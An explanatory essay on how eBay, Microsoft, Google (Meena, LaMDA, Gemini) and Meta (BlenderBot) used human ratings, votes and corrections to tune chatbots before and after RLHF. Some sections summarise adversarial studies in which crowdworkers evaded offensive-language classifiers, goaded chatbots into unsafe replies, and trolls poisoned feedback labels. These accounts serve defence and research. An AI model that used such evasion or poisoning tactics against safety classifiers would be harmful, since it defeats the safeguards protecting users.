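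Simply imitating the translations in eBay's logs raised BLEU to about 34. Keeping only the five-star translations made no difference, so the improvement came from training on eBay titles, not from the ratings.

Clicks were more useful. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, Kreutzer and colleagues treated the search words as a hint about the right translation. Someone who searches for "candado" (padlock) presumably wants to see that word in the title and not "cerradura" (lock). When the model was rewarded for such matches, 68% of search words appeared in the titles, compared with 63% with imitation alone and 46% for the original model. The gain in BLEU over imitation was tiny. The team had to keep training the model to imitate at the same time, because otherwise it would have learned to output only the search words.

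Explicit feedback might have worked better if users had been asked for it differently. In June 2018, Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov proposed in *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation* that eBay's users highlight the correct part of a translation, but they tested this only on simulated feedback. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), another paper from Kreutzer's line of work, found that a translation model could learn from real human judgements, and that the reliability of those judgements mattered most.

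OpenAI's comparisons were noisy too. In the GPT-2 study, paid labellers picked the same option out of four as the researchers only 38% of the time for sentiment and 46% for summaries of Reddit posts. Random guessing would match 25% of the time. Training on these comparisons still worked, because a model can learn from noisy ratings if the errors average out. eBay's star ratings, however, seem to have contained almost no information about translation quality.

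### Reddit votes as a reward model

*Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used a much larger supply of free judgements, the votes and replies on Reddit comments. Its five authors, all at Microsoft Research, considered it too expensive to label conversations at scale.

Raw vote counts are misleading, because a dull comment in a popular thread can beat a good one elsewhere, and early comments get more attention. The team therefore compared only replies to the same comment, posted within an hour of each other, where one had clearly done better. Together with examples for telling human replies from fake ones, this gave 133 million pairs. The resulting models, called DialogRPT, used the GPT-2 architecture with a final layer that outputs a single score, and their training loss was mathematically the same as that of an RLHF reward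 model.

The DialogRPT models predicted which of two replies had more upvotes 68% of the time, and which had more direct replies 75% of the time. Ranking replies by the probability a dialogue model assigned them, a common method at the time, was no better than chance. Among replies to "I love NLP!" (natural language processing), DialogRPT gave "Me too!" low scores on every measure and gave the highest upvote score to one offering a free textbook.

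However, popularity on Reddit was not enough to judge a chatbot's replies. The team showed people 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies and asked which they preferred. The Reddit scores alone picked the preferred reply 63% of the time. Multiplying them by a separate score for how human a reply sounded raised this to 79%. The Reddit models had learned almost entirely from text written by people, so they had had little chance to learn to give nonsense a low score. A year later, *Proto* (2021) described another chatbot, whose makers tried DialogRPT for ranking replies and used only the model of human-likeness.

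Gao and colleagues had a large pre-trained generator, a reward model built in the same way as OpenAI's, and a small set of comparisons made for the purpose. They used the reward model only for ranking. They suggested reinforcement learning as future work in the same month that Stiennon and colleagues reported using it to produce much better summaries. They cite OpenAI's GPT-2 paper but none of OpenAI's papers on learning from preferences, although the one that applied RLHF to GPT-2 was a year old. DialogRPT is therefore good evidence that a company's researchers could build the reward model on their own.

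### What was missing

| Work | Who did it | Human signal | What it trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serban and colleagues, 2017 | Academics, with Amazon's support | Paid scores and user ratings | The choice among replies, by reinforcement learning |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, 2018 | eBay staff and academics | Shoppers' stars and clicks | A whole translation model, by several methods |
| Yi and colleagues, 2019 | Mostly Amazon staff | Paid yes-or-no labels | A whole small generator, without reinforcement learning |
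| Jaques and colleagues, 2019 | Academics | Reactions in users' messages | A whole small generator, by reinforcement learning |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | OpenAI researchers | Paid comparisons | A large pre-trained generator, by reinforcement learning |
| Gao and colleagues, 2020 | Microsoft researchers | Reddit votes and replies | A ranker |

By the summer of 2019, people outside the safety community had used every main component of RLHF on language, but had not combined them all. Ziegler and colleagues knew most of this work. They cite the eBay, Amazon and MIT papers, and a Facebook (now Meta) study that trained a bot on what users said it should have replied. They describe their own contribution as combining pre-trained language models with learning from human preferences.

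The main obstacle was probably that neither the Montreal nor the Amazon team had a generator worth training. Human labels were a smaller problem. The Montreal team bought almost 200,000 scores, more than three times the 60,000 comparisons that OpenAI used for summaries, though scores are harder to give consistently than comparisons. Once GPT-2 existed, OpenAI needed only months to tune it, so a product team had little time to do it first. A defender of the market-demand claim can fairly say that other teams were working toward the same goal and OpenAI reached it first.

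*Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Ryu et al., 2022) describes a bot that talked about animals with users of Google Assistant. Crowdworkers rated each of the bot's utterances, and Q-learning used the ratings as rewards to train the choice of what to say next. In a live experiment, the bot trained this way had longer conversations and received more explicit positive feedback than one trained without reinforcement learning. All 11 authors worked at Google, and the system was part of a major product months before ChatGPT was released.

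Cohen and colleagues' system was still a descendant of MILABOT, which they call similar in spirit, and it chose among candidate utterances instead of training a generator. They argue that reinforcement learning on individual words involves too many possible actions, makes it hard to tell which choice deserved the reward, and can leave a model producing incomprehensible sentences. Those objections were reasonable for the small generators of 2019, but when the paper appeared in August 2022, InstructGPT had been OpenAI's default model for developers for seven months.

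## How did Google tune LaMDA for quality and safety?

The Montreal and Amazon teams may never have arrived at RLHF because they had no generator worth training. Google's researchers had one by January 2022. It was LaMDA, a chatbot built on a language model nearly as large as GPT-3, and they had paid people to rate tens of thousands of its replies. They used the ratings in several ways, but not for reinforcement learning.

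### Meena

LaMDA grew out of Meena, which Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. They trained Meena, a neural network with 2.6 billion parameters, on 40 billion words of public social media conversation.

Crowdworkers rated the chatbot's quality by judging whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific, because it would suit dozens of other remarks. The team added the specificity rating because bland replies do so well on sensibleness. It built a trivial bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft. None of the trivial bot's replies were specific, so its two scores averaged 35%,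 compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

In open conversation, the basic version of Meena averaged 72%, and people talking to each other averaged 86%. XiaoIce scored only 31%, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. Its makers told the Google team that the version on the social network Weibo was limited, and they had designed XiaoIce for long-term engagement, which neither question measures.

Meena generated 20 candidate replies and sent the one it gave the highest probability, a method called sample-and-rank. Human ratings played no part in the choice. This method raised the average score by about 10 points over sending a single sample. Better sampling settings and a rule against repetition raised the full version's score to 79%. A classifier also removed candidates that might be toxic.

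Google used its ratings of Meena's replies to measure the model, not to tune it. Adiwardana and colleagues had good reason to think this was enough, because human scores across versions of Meena rose almost in step with the model's skill at predicting the next token (R² = 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect fit). If that trend continued, a better language model would reach human level without learning from raters. They did, however, suggest trying other ways of ranking candidate replies.

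### Rules and ratings

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, had a much better language model than Meena. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many, and the team pre-trained it on 1.56 trillion words of dialogue and web text. Larger models chatted better, but they were still far behind people at avoiding harmful and unsupported statements. So the team collected human judgements of quality, safety and groundedness (whether known sources support a reply's factual claims) and trained the model on them.

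For quality, the team kept Meena's two questions, whether a reply was sensible and whether it was specific, and added a third, whether it was interesting. Someone who asks how to throw a ball could be told to pick it up and then throw it, which is sensible and specific but not much help. Raters marked a reply as interesting if it was likely to catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or if it was witty, unexpected or insightful. Thoppilan and colleagues write that they wanted interesting replies, which they distinguished from replies that keep the user talking. XiaoIce's labellers had been asked, more or less, to favour replies that keep the user talking.

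Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, each 14 to 30 turns long. Five other crowdworkers then judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting, and a reply met a criterion if at least three of them said yes. A reply had to be sensible to count as specific, and specific to count as interesting. The paper gives the total number of turns as both 121,000 and 61,000. The larger figure averages about 19 turns per conversation, which fits the required length, so the smaller one may count only LaMDA's turns.

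For safety, the team wrote down rules that LaMDA should never break, based on the AI principles Google had published in 2018. They come in three groups:

- Risks of harm. These rules cover instructions for violence and encouragement of self-harm, but also medical and financial advice, sexual content, gratuitous profanity, and the promotion of alcohol or gambling.
- Unjust treatment of people. LaMDA should not use slurs, compare groups of people to animals or disease, or claim that one group is inferior to another.
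- Misinformation and divisive opinions. LaMDA should not spread conspiracy theories, contradict medical consensus, or take a position for or against a political party.

Many of the rules could appear in any large website's content policy. None concerns an AI system escaping human control, though the team lists LaMDA's potential to manipulate users as a topic for later research.

The safety data came from 8,000 shorter conversations totaling 48,000 turns. People chatted freely in some, raised a topic they considered sensitive in others, and tried to provoke LaMDA into breaking the rules in the rest. Three crowdworkers checked each reply, and it counted as safe only if at least two cleared it on every rule. About 86% of the replies passed. Among those that failed, harm was the most common problem, well ahead of bias and misinformation.

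### One model that writes and scores

LaMDA writes replies and also acts as its own discriminator. To make this possible, the team turned each rating into text. A training example contains the conversation so far, a reply, the name of an attribute such as "sensible", and a 1 or a 0. The model learns to predict that final digit, just as it learned to predict the next token in pre-training. To score a new reply, the system adds the word "sensible" after it and reads the probability that the model gives to a 1. This takes very little compute because the model only has to process a few more tokens, whereas a separate reward model would have to process the whole conversation and reply again.

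When a user sends a message, LaMDA generates several candidates. The system throws out any whose predicted safety falls below a threshold, and ranks the others by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the probability that the reply has that attribute. The highest possible score is 5. The team gave sensibleness a triple weight because that worked well in practice.

Suppose a user complains of a headache that has lasted all week, and the threshold is 0.80. The replies and numbers below are invented.

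| Candidate | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recommends a strong painkiller, with an anecdote | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.65, but discarded |
| B sympathises and asks what happened a week ago | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 3.80 |
| C is sorry to hear it | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.25 |

The system sends B. A has the best ranking score by far, but the system removes it before the ranking because it fails the safety threshold. If the system had simply added the safety score to the others, A would have won. C is safer and more sensible than B, but it ranks lower because it is dull and safety stops counting once a reply has passed the threshold.

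The team also used the scores to change what LaMDA writes, as well as to filter and rank its replies. It ran the discriminators over 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training data, kept the 800,000 that scored as safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and trained LaMDA to imitate them through supervised fine-tuning. As in RLHF, the team trained a model to predict human judgements, then applied it to far more text than people had rated.

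The big difference is that LaMDA did not write this text itself. It was trained once to imitate existing conversations, and it learned nothing from the 1.7 million turns that failed the filter. But it also had no chance to discover strange replies that its discriminator overrated, so it had little need for a KL penalty.

To improve groundedness, the team relied more on corrections than on ratings. In another 4,000 conversations, crowdworkers looked for factual claims in LaMDA's replies, wrote search queries to check them, and edited the replies to fit what they found. The team trained LaMDA to imitate both the queries and the edits, and gave it access to a search system, a calculator and a translator. In one of the paper's examples, a draft reply gives the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31. A search returns 35, and LaMDA corrects the reply before the user sees it.

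### What the tuning achieved

The appendix to the paper gives these percentages, as judged by crowdworkers:

| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, pre-trained only | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 84.8 | 45.0 |
| 137 billion parameters, pre-trained only | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 | 57.9 |
| The same, tuned for quality and safety | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 | 94.6 | 67.9 |
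| The same, also trained to use search (LaMDA) | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 |

Making LaMDA almost 70 times larger raised its safety score by only about three percentage points, mostly between 2 and 8 billion parameters. Tuning the largest model for quality and safety cut its share of unsafe replies from 12% to 5.4%. The smallest model with tuning was safer than the largest without it (93.8% against 88.0%). This is roughly what we should expect, since a larger model imitates unpleasant text along with the rest. The labelled data used for tuning amounted to less than 0.001% of the pre-training data.

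The untuned model already used Meena's kind of sample-and-rank, with 16 candidates, so the improvement came from human judgements and not just from having more replies to choose from. The published results do not separate the effects of the filter and the ranking from those of fine-tuning on 800,000 turns, so it is unclear whether LaMDA learned to write much better replies or mostly got better at picking them.

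Tuning changed some answers dramatically. When asked which essential oils to use for a kidney infection, the untuned model answered "Uranium", while LaMDA told the user to see a doctor. But the tuned reply was not always better. When a user felt depressed, the untuned model suggested a walk, then a friend, then a psychiatrist, while LaMDA recommended watching stand-up comedy to forget about it.

The team also tested LaMDA in assigned roles. After a single greeting in which LaMDA introduced itself as Mount Everest, 65% of its messages were helpful, compared with 18% for the untuned model. When it acted as a music recommender, 57% were helpful, compared with 31%. A message had to be correct to count as helpful, so the search system probably accounts for much of the improvement. About 30% of LaMDA's replies as Mount Everest still contained facts that could not be traced to a known source.

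The safety figures need some caution because the test used provocations held back from the data collected for tuning, and raters judged the replies by the same rules. Thoppilan and colleagues say their participants tended to find common problems and miss rare ones, which may be more serious. The participants and safety raters were all in the United States, and people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented. A single safety score also treats a mildly offensive remark and a dangerous one alike. Because raters judged one reply at a time, the method cannot detect harm that builds up slowly, such as a user becoming dependent on the bot. Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022), a blog post about the project, calls the safety metric "very early work".

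### How independent was LaMDA?

All the authors worked at Google when they did the research, and none of the project's stated aims was to keep advanced AI under control. But they had some contact with people who did have that aim. The Meena team thanked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jianfeng Gao of the XiaoIce team for comments on a draft. The LaMDA team thanked Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and David Luan, who had been a vice president at OpenAI. The acknowledgements don't show what anyone discussed, but it would be surprising if nobody on the project had heard of RLHF.

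Thoppilan and colleagues cite neither Christiano and colleagues nor Stiennon and colleagues. They trace their safety method to earlier work on chatbots with a separate layer for detecting unsafe output, including Meena and Meta's work on safety classifiers. LaMDA's ranking method is an obvious extension of Meena's, with predicted human ratings in place of the model's own probabilities.

Yet the paper also describes its safety work as "a process for AI value alignment", and it cites three papers from OpenAI and DeepMind that come close to the subject:

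- PALMS (2021), in which OpenAI researchers fine-tuned a model on a small set of texts that expressed chosen values. The LaMDA team calls its own strategy similar and borrowed some of the PALMS test questions, among them the one about kidney infections.
- WebGPT (December 2021), an OpenAI model that answers questions by searching the web. OpenAI trained a reward model for it, but the LaMDA team mentions only that it learned by imitating people.
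- *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), a DeepMind paper on how language models can end up pursuing the wrong goals. The LaMDA team cites it in passing, in a remark about defining politeness. One of its authors, Geoffrey Irving, had also worked on OpenAI's 2019 paper that applied RLHF to GPT-2.

These citations show that the team read the safety community's work and took some of its vocabulary and tests, but not that the team adopted the method. WebGPT in particular appeared only weeks before the LaMDA paper, too late to have had much influence on LaMDA's design.

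The team wanted a chatbot that people could use and that satisfied Google's principles on bias, accountability and harm to users, which the company had adopted after employees protested against its work for the US military. RLHF for language models had already been public for more than two years, so the team could have borrowed it, but the method it built seems to derive from earlier chatbots instead.

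LaMDA is therefore good evidence that a product team would arrive at discriminators, sample-and-rank and filtered fine-tuning without the safety community. It is also fairly strong evidence against the rest of the market-demand claim. The team had a large pre-trained generator, plenty of ratings, a working scorer and a published recipe for the missing step, but it still had not taken that step in the month when OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its customers.

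A defender of the claim could answer that LaMDA did not need reinforcement learning, because sample-and-rank can get most of the benefit without the cost and instability of training such a large model against its own scorer. Cohen and colleagues, also at Google, were still arguing later that year that reinforcement learning on individual words was impractical. That may well be how things looked inside the company, but if so, it also explains why Google would have been in no hurry to develop RLHF by itself.

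### Why Google held its chatbots back

The LaMDA team also had no customers, unlike OpenAI. When Adiwardana and Luong (2020) announced Meena in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, they wrote that Google was not releasing a public demo because of safety and bias challenges.

Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, published in March 2023, gives a fuller account, based largely on current and former employees. Daniel De Freitas started Meena as a side project, and the engineer Noam Shazeer later joined him. They asked Google to give outside researchers access, to build the chatbot into Google Assistant, and to put a demo online. Executives refused several times. According to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, executives rejected a release of Meena because it did not meet the company's principles on safety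 and fairness. Some employees were also thinking of Microsoft's Tay.

Assistant had more than 500 million monthly users at the time, and its team experimented with using LaMDA to answer questions. But the public saw only staged conversations, such as one at Google's developer conference in May 2021 in which LaMDA spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto. According to Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google later fired, the company considered releasing LaMDA at its 2022 conference but dropped the plan after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused internal controversy.

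Ethical and commercial motives are hard to separate here. Fox Business reports that executives feared for Google's reputation and for its search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. Shazeer described it to Business Insider (2023) as a matter of "how much you're risking versus how much you have to gain from it". A Google spokesman gave a less cynical explanation, that a research prototype is a long way from a product people can safely use every day. That was true of LaMDA, since a chatbot that responds badly to 5% of provocative messages would produce an enormous number of bad replies on a service the size of Assistant.

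Commercial pressure thus gave Google reason to make LaMDA safer but also to avoid selling it. A small company with no reputation to lose has less reason to hold back a product. De Freitas and Shazeer left in late 2021 to found the company behind Character.AI, which released its chatbots the following year. Google's caution would probably not have kept such products off the market for long.

Competition changed Google's mind. About ten weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, Google announced its chatbot Bard and told reporters that it wanted testers to have it even if it wasn't perfect. According to PhoneArena's summary of a Bloomberg report, Google's ethics staff had argued against even a limited release. ChatGPT was built with RLHF, so we can't infer from this episode how quickly Google would have moved without the safety researchers. The episode does suggest that a company can hold back a capable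 chatbot for years if no rival pressures it to release one.

### From Bard to Gemini

Bard first ran on a small version of LaMDA. Google's *An important next step on our AI journey* explains that a smaller model needs less computing power, so Google could offer it to more people and get more feedback. Search Engine Land's *Googlers urged to help improve Bard, its AI chatbot* reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai asked employees to spend two to four hours helping to improve it. Employees rewriting Bard's answers were to keep them "polite, casual and approachable", write in the first person and express no opinions. Supervised fine-tuning uses rewritten answers of this kind as training data. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023 (Hsiao and Collins, 2023, *Try Bard and share your feedback*).

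Google later moved Bard from LaMDA to its PaLM 2 language model, and then to Gemini. By the end of 2023, it was using RLHF. *Gemini* (2023), the models' technical report, describes the standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning. Raters compared candidate replies and also judged single ones. For many abilities, the report notes, it is easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning improved on supervised fine-tuning alone. Google repeated the process, collecting new ratings to improve the reward model as the language model pushed against the reward model's limits.

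The report's citations indicate that Google adopted RLHF from safety-linked laboratories rather than developing it from LaMDA. For supervised fine-tuning, the report cites, among others, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI. For RLHF, it cites a 2022 paper from Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers who were worried about advanced AI. Its account of post-training mentions LaMDA only as an example of balancing several objectives.

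Google did keep LaMDA's method, though, in the Gemini app. According to Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated in July 2024, a model already tuned with RLHF drafts several replies to a user's message. The system then checks each reply against Google's safety policies and ranks the remaining ones by quality. This is the same filter-and-rank procedure that the LaMDA team used in 2022, applied to a better-trained generator.

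Since then, Google has put more of its effort into reinforcement learning. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the company gave this stage more computing power and made it more stable over longer training runs. Some of the rewards now come from answers that a program can verify and others from assessments that models generate, so human ratings are no longer the only source of feedback.

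## How did Meta's BlenderBot learn from human feedback?

While Google kept LaMDA away from the public, Meta put a larger chatbot, BlenderBot 3, on an open website in August 2022 and asked visitors to rate what it wrote. The group that built it, at Facebook AI Research (later Meta AI), had been trying since 2016 to make bots learn from the people they talk to. Jason Weston co-wrote the group's main papers on the subject from 2016 to 2023, so we can follow one line of work from before modern RLHF existed until after ChatGPT.

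### Learning from what people say back

Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, trained a bot to answer questions about films by picking from a list of possible answers. After each answer, a "teacher" gave a comment, a numerical reward or both. The team used the rewards in REINFORCE, a standard policy gradient algorithm, and also tried forward prediction, a less common method in which the bot learns to predict the teacher's comment. To predict "No, the answer is Timothy Dalton", the bot needs some idea of the right answer, so learning to predict comments also improves its answers.

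The team tested REINFORCE only with a simulated teacher. In the test with people, crowdworkers commented on 10,000 of the bot's answers, but the rewards came from an answer key. A bot trained on just 1,000 questions with known answers got 33.3% of test questions right. Adding the comments raised this to 43.1%, and then adding a reward for every correct answer raised it to 44.1%.

Forward prediction was unstable in the simulator. Once the bot was nearly always right, it received almost only praise and learned to predict the same comment every time. In one run, its accuracy fell from 100% to 30% between two rounds of training. Balancing the positive and negative comments fixed the problem.

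Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, moved from film questions to small talk. Their "self-feeding chatbot" used a classifier to estimate whether the user was satisfied. If the user seemed happy, the bot saved the user's own message as an example to imitate. If not, it asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and learned to predict the answer. The users were crowdworkers, and the bot chose its replies from about 128,000 that people had written.

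Ratings of only 1,000 replies were enough to train a fairly good satisfaction classifier. The self-feeding examples helped most when the bot had few human conversations to learn from. With 20,000 training examples from such conversations, adding the self-feeding examples raised the bot's accuracy at picking the right reply out of 20 candidates from 30.3% to 39.7%. With the full 131,000, accuracy rose from 44.7% to 46.3%.

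The satisfaction classifier judged a reply by the user's next message, such as "What are you talking about?". It resembles an early reward model, but it couldn't score a reply before a user had responded to it, as RLHF requires. Hancock and colleagues also tried training the bot on its own replies when users seemed satisfied with them, but dropped this method because it lowered accuracy from 44.7% to 40.4%. That result gave them little reason to try RLHF, where a model learns entirely from its own replies.

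This is the Facebook study that Ziegler and colleagues cited, so at this stage the influence ran from Facebook to OpenAI.

### Attack, retrain, repeat

The group's work on offensive language used human judgements differently. Classifiers trained on ordinary examples of abuse are easy to fool, as anyone who has evaded a swear filter knows. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, borrowed an idea from computer security, where one team writes a program and another looks for holes in it. Their version had four steps:

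1. Train a classifier on existing data, in this case comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.
2. Ask crowdworkers to write messages that they consider offensive but the classifier marks as safe.
3. Retrain the classifier on the messages that got through.
4. Send the crowdworkers back to attack the new version.

Each attacker could score up to five points a round, with two attempts at each point. The average score was 4.56 against the original classifier, 2.56 in the second round and 1.6 in the third. In the later rounds a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one, but this made little difference, because the original caught almost nothing that the latest one missed.

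The attackers soon stopped swearing and turned to negation, figures of speech and insults that depend on knowledge of the world. For comparison, the team asked other crowdworkers simply to write offensive messages, and trained a classifier on the same number of these messages. It scored 41.8 on the attackers' messages using F1, a measure that combines the share of offensive messages a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The classifier trained on three rounds of attacks scored 67.6. Training on the attacks lowered the score on the original Wikipedia comments from 83.3 to 78.0.

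Attackers did even better, averaging 2.89 points, when they could reply within a conversation. A classifier needs the earlier messages to catch some of these replies. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless on its own but harmful as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?"

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) then had crowdworkers try to goad the chatbots themselves, including the first BlenderBot, into offensive replies. The crowdworkers marked each reply as safe or unsafe, and three other people checked the labels. About 40% of the messages in the 5,784 conversations collected were offensive. The bots wrote a third of these, which made up roughly a quarter of all the bots' messages.

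The team used these labels to train a better classifier, which could block an unsafe reply so that the chatbot changed the subject instead. But Facebook was releasing its models for anyone to download, and users could switch the filter off. Xu and colleagues therefore also developed "baked-in" safety, which needed no filter while the bot was running. They ran a safety classifier over the training conversations, replaced replies with safe ones wherever it found a problem, and trained the chatbot on the result. In their experiments, this chatbot was safer than other generators without a filter and about as engaging.

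Baked-in safety uses human feedback to tune the generator through supervised fine-tuning. Like LaMDA, which came more than a year later, it uses a classifier to select what the model should imitate.

### BlenderBot 3

The largest version of BlenderBot 3 had 175 billion parameters and was built on OPT-175B, a language model that Meta had released to researchers. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a single model performs a series of small tasks, or modules, with a code in its input specifying which one to do. The model first decides whether to search the web and whether to consult its memory of the user. If it searches, it writes a query, picks a useful passage from the results and bases its reply on that passage. It also condenses what the user has said into short notes for its memory, so "Yes, it's all true, my cat is black!" becomes "I have a black cat."

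Meta opened the site to adults in the United States. Visitors could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on every message. After a thumbs-down, they could label the message off topic, nonsensical, rude, spam or "other". The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better, much as the self-feeding chatbot had.

A safety classifier, trained partly on the data from the earlier attacks, checked both the user's messages and the bot's replies. The bot also had a list of forbidden words and prepared answers for subjects such as self-harm and Covid. If the classifier or the word list found a problem, the bot changed the subject. BlenderBot 2 had relied on training the model itself to avoid unsafe replies, but Shuster and colleagues went back to a separate classifier because it had been safer in their tests.

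In early use, visitors flagged 0.16% of the large model's messages as rude or inappropriate, or about 15 of 9,197. They marked about 1.1% as off topic and about the same share as nonsensical, and gave a thumbs-up to 4%. The complaint rates understate the bot's problems, because most people never press a feedback button. When Meta later paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of messages from the site, the crowdworkers rated 16.9% as bad and 1.1% as inappropriate, while visitors had given a thumbs-down to only 2.2% and flagged 0.1% as inappropriate.

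Shuster and colleagues also compared BlenderBot 3 with InstructGPT on questions about recent news. Judges found BlenderBot's answers more up to date 82% of the time and more specific 76% of the time, as expected from a bot that can search the web. The two were about equally truthful, and InstructGPT's answers were slightly more sensible.

### Which kind of feedback works best?

Before the launch, the team had tested several kinds of feedback and several ways of learning from it. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers ask bots for help with more than 1,000 tasks, from finding healthy recipes to choosing gravel for a driveway. The workers marked each reply as satisfactory or not and explained in their own words what was wrong with the bad ones. They also identified what had failed and, depending on the fault, supplied a better search query,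 pointed to the passage the bot should have used, or wrote a better reply.

The simplest way to use this feedback was to train the bot to imitate the corrected replies. "Module corrections" in the table below add training on the better queries and passages, so that each part of the system learns from its own mistakes. The team used the good-or-bad labels to train a small reward model with 311 million parameters. This model either ranked candidate replies (sample-and-rank) or selected the best ones for the bot to imitate, which Xu and colleagues call reward-based learning.

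Meta's paper compares its reward-based learning to LaMDA's training, but Meta's method was closer to RLHF. LaMDA imitated existing conversations that had scored well, while Meta's bot wrote new replies and imitated the ones its reward model scored highest. It still learned nothing from the replies that scored badly.

The same group also used the labels to train Director, a method that steers a reply while the model is writing it. Director adds a second output to the language model, which estimates whether each possible next token would lead towards a reply people like. As an invented example, suppose the model is 60% likely to continue with "sports" and 40% with "films", and the second output scores them 0.2 and 0.9. In the simplest version, multiplying each probability by its score gives 0.12 and 0.36, so after rescaling to total 100%, the chance of "films" rises to 75%. Unlike sample-and-rank,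 Director can help even when none of the model's ordinary replies would have been good.

The table gives the percentage of replies that crowdworkers judged good, for BlenderBot 2 and for SeeKeR, a newer Meta chatbot that made better use of web searches.

| Feedback and method | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 49.3 |
| Good/bad labels, sample-and-rank | 36.1 | 53.7 |
| Good/bad labels, reward-based learning | 36.4 | – |
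| Comments in the workers' own words | 37.0 | 51.3 |
| Good/bad labels, Director | 37.8 | 55.5 |
| Corrected replies | 40.3 | 52.2 |
| Module corrections | 42.0 | 56.7 |
| Module corrections and good/bad labels, Director | 47.0 | 59.1 |

Every kind of feedback helped, and the most detailed kind helped most. Reward-based learning did poorly, slightly raising BlenderBot 2's share of good replies but lowering its average rating for a whole conversation from 3.09 to 2.83 out of 5. The team did not try RLHF itself, so the study cannot show whether Director was better than RLHF, which OpenAI was already using commercially.

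Paid workers will make module corrections, such as writing a better search query, if asked, but Xu and colleagues expected that such requests might put off ordinary users and make them leave. They thought a quick rating or a casual comment might be best for a public chatbot.

BlenderBot 3 learned from the module corrections and many other dialogue datasets, and scored 64.8% on the same test. OPT-175B scored 43.0% when given only a few examples of the task. The corrections came from conversations with models about a sixtieth the size of BlenderBot 3, so a company could apparently keep using old feedback as its models grew. At launch, BlenderBot 3 had not been trained against any reward model.

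### Helpers and trolls

Microsoft's Tay had shown that a chatbot can learn the wrong things from the public. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, looked for ways to use honest feedback and ignore the rest. They took messages with known labels, safe or unsafe, and assigned them to imaginary users. Half of the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls, who reversed 80% of their labels. A classifier trained on everybody's labels misclassified 31% of new messages, compared with 4% when all users were helpers.

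The team's best method relied on trolls' tendency to be repeat offenders. They trained a classifier on part of the data and used it to check the labels in the rest. If a user's labels disagreed with the classifier too often, they threw out everything from that user. They then removed any remaining labels that looked wrong. This cut the error rate to 12%, close to the 8% they got by removing exactly the right data.

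None of the methods for handling trolls did better than ordinary training against what the team called "gaslight trolls", who submit only subtly offensive messages and label them all as safe. Ordinary training had an error rate of 21% in this case, and the method that worked best elsewhere had an error rate of 28%. The training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the methods had nothing to compare the trolls' labels with. Ju and colleagues thought real users might well behave like this.

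In the data Meta analysed from the bot's first three and a half months of public use, about 30% of people were hostile to it or sent it toxic messages. Crowdworkers rated 83% of the bot's messages as good, but only 66% of the humans'.

News coverage and social media seem to have made the hostility worse. The small number of visitors Meta attracted with advertisements before the launch were much less hostile. After the press and social media took notice, many visitors wanted to talk about divisive politics, or about Facebook, Meta and its chief executive. Nobody can say how much of this was due to Meta's reputation, but feedback from a public launch may come from very different people than the company expects to serve.

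### What BlenderBot 3x gained

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, used this data to build an improved version called BlenderBot 3x. They trained a reward model to predict whether people would call a message good. When trained on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the public, the model was right 80.7% of the time, and removing unreliable users raised this to 82.0%. When trained on only 22,928 labels from crowdworkers, it was right 88.8% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the crowdworkers' labels, because crowdworkers also labelled the test messages. The public ratings were still clearly useful, unlike eBay's star ratings.

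The team then used the reward model's scores to train the chatbot. The chatbot learned to imitate replies that scored well, and a method called Cringe loss trained it away from replies that scored badly. For each token in a bad reply, Cringe loss picks another token to which the chatbot also gave a high probability, and training makes that token more probable relative to the bad one. The chatbot can then write new replies for the reward model to label, and the process can repeat.

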